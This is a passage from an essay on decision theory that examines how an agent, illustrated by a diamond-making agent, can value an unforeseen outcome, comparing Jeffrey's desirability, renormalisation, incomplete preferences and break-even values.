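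Steele and Stefánsson give the best answer to someone who lacks a preference, which is that she can form one from evidence. Suppose the patient looks up earlier medicines of the same type. She judges that three quarters of their unforeseen effects were as far below failure as failure is below success, and that one quarter were as good as success. On the scale where success is 1 and failure is 0, the average is 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 1 = −1/2. When the scale changes, this average changes in the same way as the other utilities, as any average with fixed weights does.

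This works only if the next surprise will resemble earlier ones, and the patient must decide which medicines are similar enough to count. If the new medicine is a pill of a familiar type, she may find many similar ones. Cooling the whole planet has no close precedent, and Steele and Stefánsson claim only that people can make a rough estimate in such cases. That is often enough. The new medicine is the better choice for any utility of x above −1, so the patient only needs to judge whether an unforeseen effect would, on average, be further below failure than failure is below success. If she can't judge even that, none of these theories gives her a reason to choose one medicine over the other.

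## Attempts at a truly neutral value: the status quo, renormalising, and no ranking

Someone who can't judge whether an unknown outcome would be good or bad may want to give it a neutral default value. No fixed number is neutral in every choice, but the default could instead be whatever utility the agent currently expects. The agent could also leave the unknown outcome out of its calculations, or decline to rank it.

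The diamond-making agent provides a test, on the scale where no diamond has utility 0 and 100 tonnes has utility 1. Option A yields 70 tonnes for sure. Option B yields 80 tonnes with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the atoms apart, leaving an unknown state. If v is the utility of that state, A is worth 0.7 and B is worth

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2·v = 0.64 + 0.2·v

### Zero as what the agent already expects

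In everyday speech, "neutral" often means roughly how things are now. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this idea a precise form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His theory assigns utilities, which he called desirabilities, to propositions such as "I go for a swim". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

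Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a swimmer who might get cramp. Suppose a swim without cramp has desirability 10, a swim with cramp has desirability −20, and the chance of cramp is 10 per cent. The desirability of the swim is then the probability-weighted average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown.

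A tautology, such as "I go for a swim or I don't", is true whatever happens, so its desirability is what the agent now expects, averaged over everything it thinks might happen. Jeffrey set this desirability to 0. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, good news then has positive desirability and bad news negative.

This zero therefore means "as good as I now expect", and it shifts with the other utilities. Suppose the agent expects 60 tonnes before it learns about A and B. The unknown state then gets a utility of 0.6, so B is worth 0.76 and beats A, which is worth 0.7. If utilities run from 1 to 2 instead, the expectation becomes 1.6, A is worth 1.7, and B is worth 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.76. B leads by 0.06 on both scales.

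The rule even survives changes that some other affine-equivariant rules don't. Most theories measure utility with arbitrary gambles, including impossible ones, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory compares only propositions, with the probabilities the agent actually gives them. Ethan Bolker, who supplied the theory's axioms, proved that this leaves the numbers less tightly fixed. In Broome's version, with tautologies at 0, we can replace every desirability U with

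a·U / (c·U + 1)

where a is positive and c·U + 1 is positive for every proposition. Each probability P must change at the same time to P·(c·U + 1).

Suppose two equally likely possibilities have desirabilities 1 and −1. Renormalising with a = 1 and c = 1/2 changes the desirabilities to 2/3 and −2, and the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4. The preferences stay the same, and the tautology is still at 0, because 3/4 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 2 = 0. But the point halfway between worst and best moves from 0 to −2/3, so a default set there falls from level with the tautology to below it. A default of "as good as I now expect" keeps its rank because it refers to a proposition the agent already ranks.

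*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a forum post, recommends Jeffrey's framework partly because it lets an agent evaluate "the process breaks the atoms apart" directly, without knowing everything that would follow or evaluating complete descriptions of the universe. The agent's evaluations only have to be consistent with each other. For example, if it finds B as good as A, the unknown state must have a utility of 0.3, because 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

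This makes it easier to express a judgement about the unknown, but the agent still has to make one. Jeffrey's theory applies the Completeness axiom to every proposition except the impossible one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes the propositions as those the agent can meaningfully entertain. An agent that can entertain "B takes me beyond my physics" must therefore assign it a desirability. A reviewer of the forum post objects that the framework offers at best a hint of a solution for agents whose physics changes. The post doesn't explain what language the propositions are in or how observations change their desirabilities.

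### A zero that moves with beliefs

The present expectation is a problematic default because it changes whenever the agent learns something. If the agent had expected 20 tonnes instead of 60 before it learned about A and B, the unknown state would have had a utility of 0.2. B would then have been worth 0.68, less than A, even though the two options and the unknown state are the same in both cases.

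An example from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* shows how far an agent's expected utility can drift. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. It initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to first pressing it on day one, 1/8 to day two, and so on, so its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, its probability of ever pressing the button is 1/3 and its expected utility is about −3.3. After three days without a press, the figures are 1/9 and about −7.8. If the agent valued an unrelated unknown outcome at its current expected utility, it would value that outcome less after each day without a press, although it had learned nothing about it.

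Schwarz considers an agent with two equally likely possible worlds, which have desirabilities 1 and −1. Suppose the agent learns that it is in the second. If that world keeps its desirability of −1, the tautology's desirability falls from 0 to −1, because the second world is now the only possibility. If the tautology stays at 0, the world's desirability must rise from −1 to 0. Schwarz regards this as a choice of scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, and recommends sticking to one.

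He is right that the choice of zero makes no important difference if every outcome has a desirability, since moving it shifts them all by the same amount. Someone who learns that the world contains much more suffering than they thought can set their zero at the world as it is and count improvements from there. This may be less discouraging, and it gives them no reason to choose differently. But if unlisted outcomes always get 0, moving the zero changes their value relative to the listed ones.

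Keeping the old zero doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent expects to make 60 tonnes and then loses most of its carbon. It can now either make 10 tonnes for sure or break the atoms apart for sure. If it keeps its old expectation as the default, it values broken atoms as much as 60 tonnes, so it breaks them. This option is attractive only because the agent's other prospects are poor. If the agent updates the default, it values broken atoms as much as 10 tonnes, so it is indifferent. In both cases, the agent's carbon supply determines the value it assigns to a state it knows nothing about. A person who says "I have nothing to lose" may be making a similar mistake, because the unknown could be worse than what they have left.

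The updated default also makes the agent reckless in the choice between A and B. Once it knows that these are its only options, its expectation v lies between 0.7, if it is sure to choose A, and 0.8, if it is sure to choose B. (In the second case, v = 0.64 + 0.2v, so v = 0.8.) The agent chooses B, which is worth at least 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78. If B led to the unknown state 99 per cent of the time, it would still be worth at least 0.008 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.701. The agent would still choose it, because under this default the unknown state is never worth less than the safe option.

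### Leaving the unknown out of the average

*Renormalising* an option means dropping the unknown outcome and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. B then scores 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, which is higher than A's 0.7. At an exit probability of 99 per cent, B still scores 0.008/0.01 = 0.8.

This method's ranking doesn't depend on the scale, because a positive affine transformation changes every score in the same way. The score is also meaningful. Schwarz shows that, with the underlying values held fixed, the desirability of one proposition on the supposition of another is the desirability of both together. B's score of 0.8 is therefore the correct desirability of "I choose B and the atoms stay intact". But the agent can choose only B, not whether the atoms stay intact.

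B's expected utility is 0.8 only if the unknown state also has a utility of 0.8, so renormalising treats broken atoms as if they were as good as 80 tonnes of diamond. If another process yields 40 tonnes when it works, renormalising treats the same broken atoms as if they were as good as 40 tonnes. In effect, each option gets its own default utility for the unknown state, equal to the average utility of its known results.

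No single value for the unknown state could produce all these rankings. Renormalising ranks the version of B with a 99 per cent exit probability above A. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's choice takes effect or it ends up with no diamond. A becomes a 50 per cent chance of 70 tonnes, worth 0.35. B becomes a 50 per cent chance of no diamond, a 0.5 per cent chance of 80 tonnes and a 49.5 per cent chance of the unknown state. Renormalising without the unknown state gives B a score of 0.004/0.505, or about 0.008, so A now ranks far above B. This reversal violates Independence, because the coin toss added the same chance of the same outcome to both options.

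Renormalising also gives the agent a reason to destroy poor results. Suppose a process yields 80 tonnes half the time and 20 tonnes the other half, for a score of 0.5. The agent could add a step that breaks the atoms apart whenever the yield would be 20 tonnes. Those cases then drop out of the average, and the score rises to 0.8.

If all options have the same exit probability and lead to the same unknown state, renormalising ranks them correctly, but so does any constant default.

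### Declining to rank

An agent can also refuse to assign the unknown any single value, which means giving up Completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered this perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard for rational agents. Some choices are hypothetical or too complex to judge. Someone may also prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the percentages are swapped, but be unable to say where between the two their preference changes. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) treats it as beyond dispute that allowing for such preferences is important.

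Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested that a theory without Completeness would need a utility with many dimensions, but they didn't develop one. Aumann instead looked for a single utility function that is higher for one lottery than another whenever the agent prefers the first. In a correction published in 1964, he showed that one of his theorems needed stronger assumptions. A more basic limitation is that such a function may also be higher for one of two lotteries when the agent has no preference between them. With v set to 0.5, for instance, B has a higher utility than A, but the agent may or may not prefer B.

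Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, removed this limitation by using a set of utility functions. Their theorem, which also appears in a 2002 draft under the pen name Manolo, concerns preferences that satisfy transitivity, Independence and a slightly stronger form of Continuity. For any such preferences there is a set of utility functions 𝒰 such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

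EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in 𝒰

If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent has no ranking of the two.

The diamond-making agent needs one utility function for each value of v that its programmers consider admissible. These functions assign the same utilities to tonnes of diamond and differ only in the utilities they assign to broken atoms. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in tastes, as opposed to indecisiveness in beliefs, where an agent has one utility function but several probability distributions.

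Each function in the set has its own arbitrary scale, so we can replace one function u with 4u + 1 and leave the others alone, as long as we also apply the change to u's utility for broken atoms. We can also leave out functions that are averages of others. If v can be anything from −1 to 1, the functions for −1 and 1 are enough, because an option that is at least as good as another under both is at least as good for every v in between.

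Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent. If v ranges from −1 to 1, B is worth between 0.44 and 0.84, so the agent can't rank it against any certain amount between 44 and 84 tonnes. Adding a tonne to A still leaves the two unranked, whereas an indifferent agent would choose A if it yielded even one extra gram.

If v could be any number at all, the unknown state would be unranked against every amount of diamond, which is as neutral as a value can be. But the agent could then compare hardly anything. Suppose it can choose between no diamond for sure and 100 tonnes with a one-in-a-million risk of the unknown state. The second option is worse if v is below −999,999 and better if v is above it, so the agent has no preference between them. With no limits on v, it can rank two options only if they have the same exit probability, which is also the only case where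 a default value for v would have cancelled out. To make other comparisons, someone has to limit v, and any limit is a claim about how good or bad the unknown state could be.

### Break-even values

Programmers often don't need to know v precisely. B beats A if 0.64 + 0.2·v is more than 0.7, which means v is above 0.3. So B is better if the unknown state is better than a guaranteed 30 tonnes of diamond. On a scale from 1 to 2, the break-even value is 1.3, which is again the utility of 30 tonnes, so programmers can make this comparison without knowing which scale the agent uses.

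In general, let s be the utility of a safe option, and let the risky option have an exit probability q and an average utility m if it stays in the domain. The break-even value is then

v* = (s − (1 − q)·m) / q

Suppose the programmers can say only that broken atoms are at best as good as 50 tonnes of diamond, and at worst as far below no diamond as 100 tonnes is above it. This puts v between −1 and 0.5 on the original scale. The table keeps B's known yield at 80 tonnes and varies its exit probability.

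| Exit probability of B | Break-even value of v | Choice if v is between −1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.2 | B |
| 5% | −1.2 | B |
| 10% | −0.2 | no ranking |
| 20% | 0.3 | no ranking |
| 50% | 0.6 | A |
| 99% | about 0.70 | A |

Even this rough range settles four of the six cases without a default. When the exit probability is small, B is worse than A only if the unknown state is catastrophic. The unknown state would have to be almost as good as A for B to be better when the exit probability is close to one. Renormalising, by contrast, selects B in every row.

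Sometimes both options can lead to an unknown state. If A also had a 5 per cent chance of breaking the atoms apart, its expected utility would be 0.665 + 0.05·v. The original version of B would then be better if v were above 1/6, or about 17 tonnes' worth. But if the two options lead to different unknown states, the programmers have to judge both states together, because no single break-even value is enough. B is better if the utility of its unknown state is above 0.125 plus a quarter of the utility of A's. For example, this threshold is −0.125 if A's unknown state has a utility of −1, but 0.375 if it has a utility of 1.

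### When the agent has to choose anyway

An agent that can't rank A and B still has to do something. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) give this as the standard justification for Completeness, that "eventually, a decision will be made". They acknowledge the opposing view that it is more rational to stay silent than to pretend to know something, and respond by giving a decision maker two rankings. She ranks one option above another objectively if she can convince others that she is right, and subjectively if others can't convince her that she is wrong. Only the objective ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked.

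Their model uses a set of probability distributions instead of a set of utility functions, and its subjective ranking compares the worst expected utility of each option. If the diamond-making agent ranked options this way with v between −1 and 1, B would be worth 0.44, so the agent would choose A. Every option that might break the atoms apart has its lowest expected utility when v is −1, so worst-case choice is the same as a default of −1. Best-case choice is likewise the same as a default of 1. By setting the ends of the range, the programmers therefore still choose a default.

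The agent could instead keep its current plan unless another is better for every admissible v. Gilboa and colleagues describe a similar rule in criminal law, where a defendant who isn't proven guilty gets the same "not guilty" verdict as one who is proven innocent. Under this rule, an agent that has planned A stays with A, and one that has planned B stays with B. No single value of v explains both choices, but the choice now depends on the agent's starting point, which has no bearing on which option is better.

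A more permissive rule lets the agent switch freely between unranked options, but this can lead to a clear loss. If v can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, A and B are unranked, and so are B and a sure 50 tonnes. The agent may therefore exchange A for B and then B for the 50 tonnes, giving up 70 tonnes for 50.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the agent can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down. If it refuses anything that is worse, for every admissible v, than an option it gave up earlier, it will keep B rather than accept 50 tonnes. Critics respond that it then behaves like an agent with an ordinary utility function. An agent with v = 0.5, for example, would make the same choices, because it prefers B to both A and 50 tonnes. The critics are right about this sequence of choices, but it doesn't commit the agent to v = 0.5. In a fresh choice between A and B, the agent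 could take A without going against any of its preferences.

The agent should also reject some unranked options. Suppose a third option, C, yields 73 tonnes with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the atoms apart. C is worth 0.657 + 0.1·v. It is better than A if v is above 0.43 and better than B if v is below 0.17, so neither A nor B beats it for every v. But a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 0.67 + 0.1·v, which is always more than C, so for each v at least one of A and B is better than C. The agent should therefore reject C and consider only options that are best for at least one admissible v. For any choice it makes under this stricter rule, an observer can name a v that explains it.

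The agent could also ask its programmers whether broken atoms are better than 30 tonnes of diamond before it chooses. If asking loses nothing, it is at least as good as choosing immediately for every v. But if the delay loses one tonne and the answer is no, the agent ends up with 69 tonnes instead of the 70 it would have had by choosing A at once. If broken atoms turn out to be as good as 100 tonnes, the agent can choose B and gain 13 tonnes' worth of utility even after the delay. Asking and choosing A are therefore also unranked, so the agent needs a rule for deciding when to ask. The programmers can't sensibly set how much diamond the agent should give up for an answer without some idea of v, because the answer is worth nothing if broken atoms are worse than 30 tonnes and 14 tonnes if they are as good as 100.
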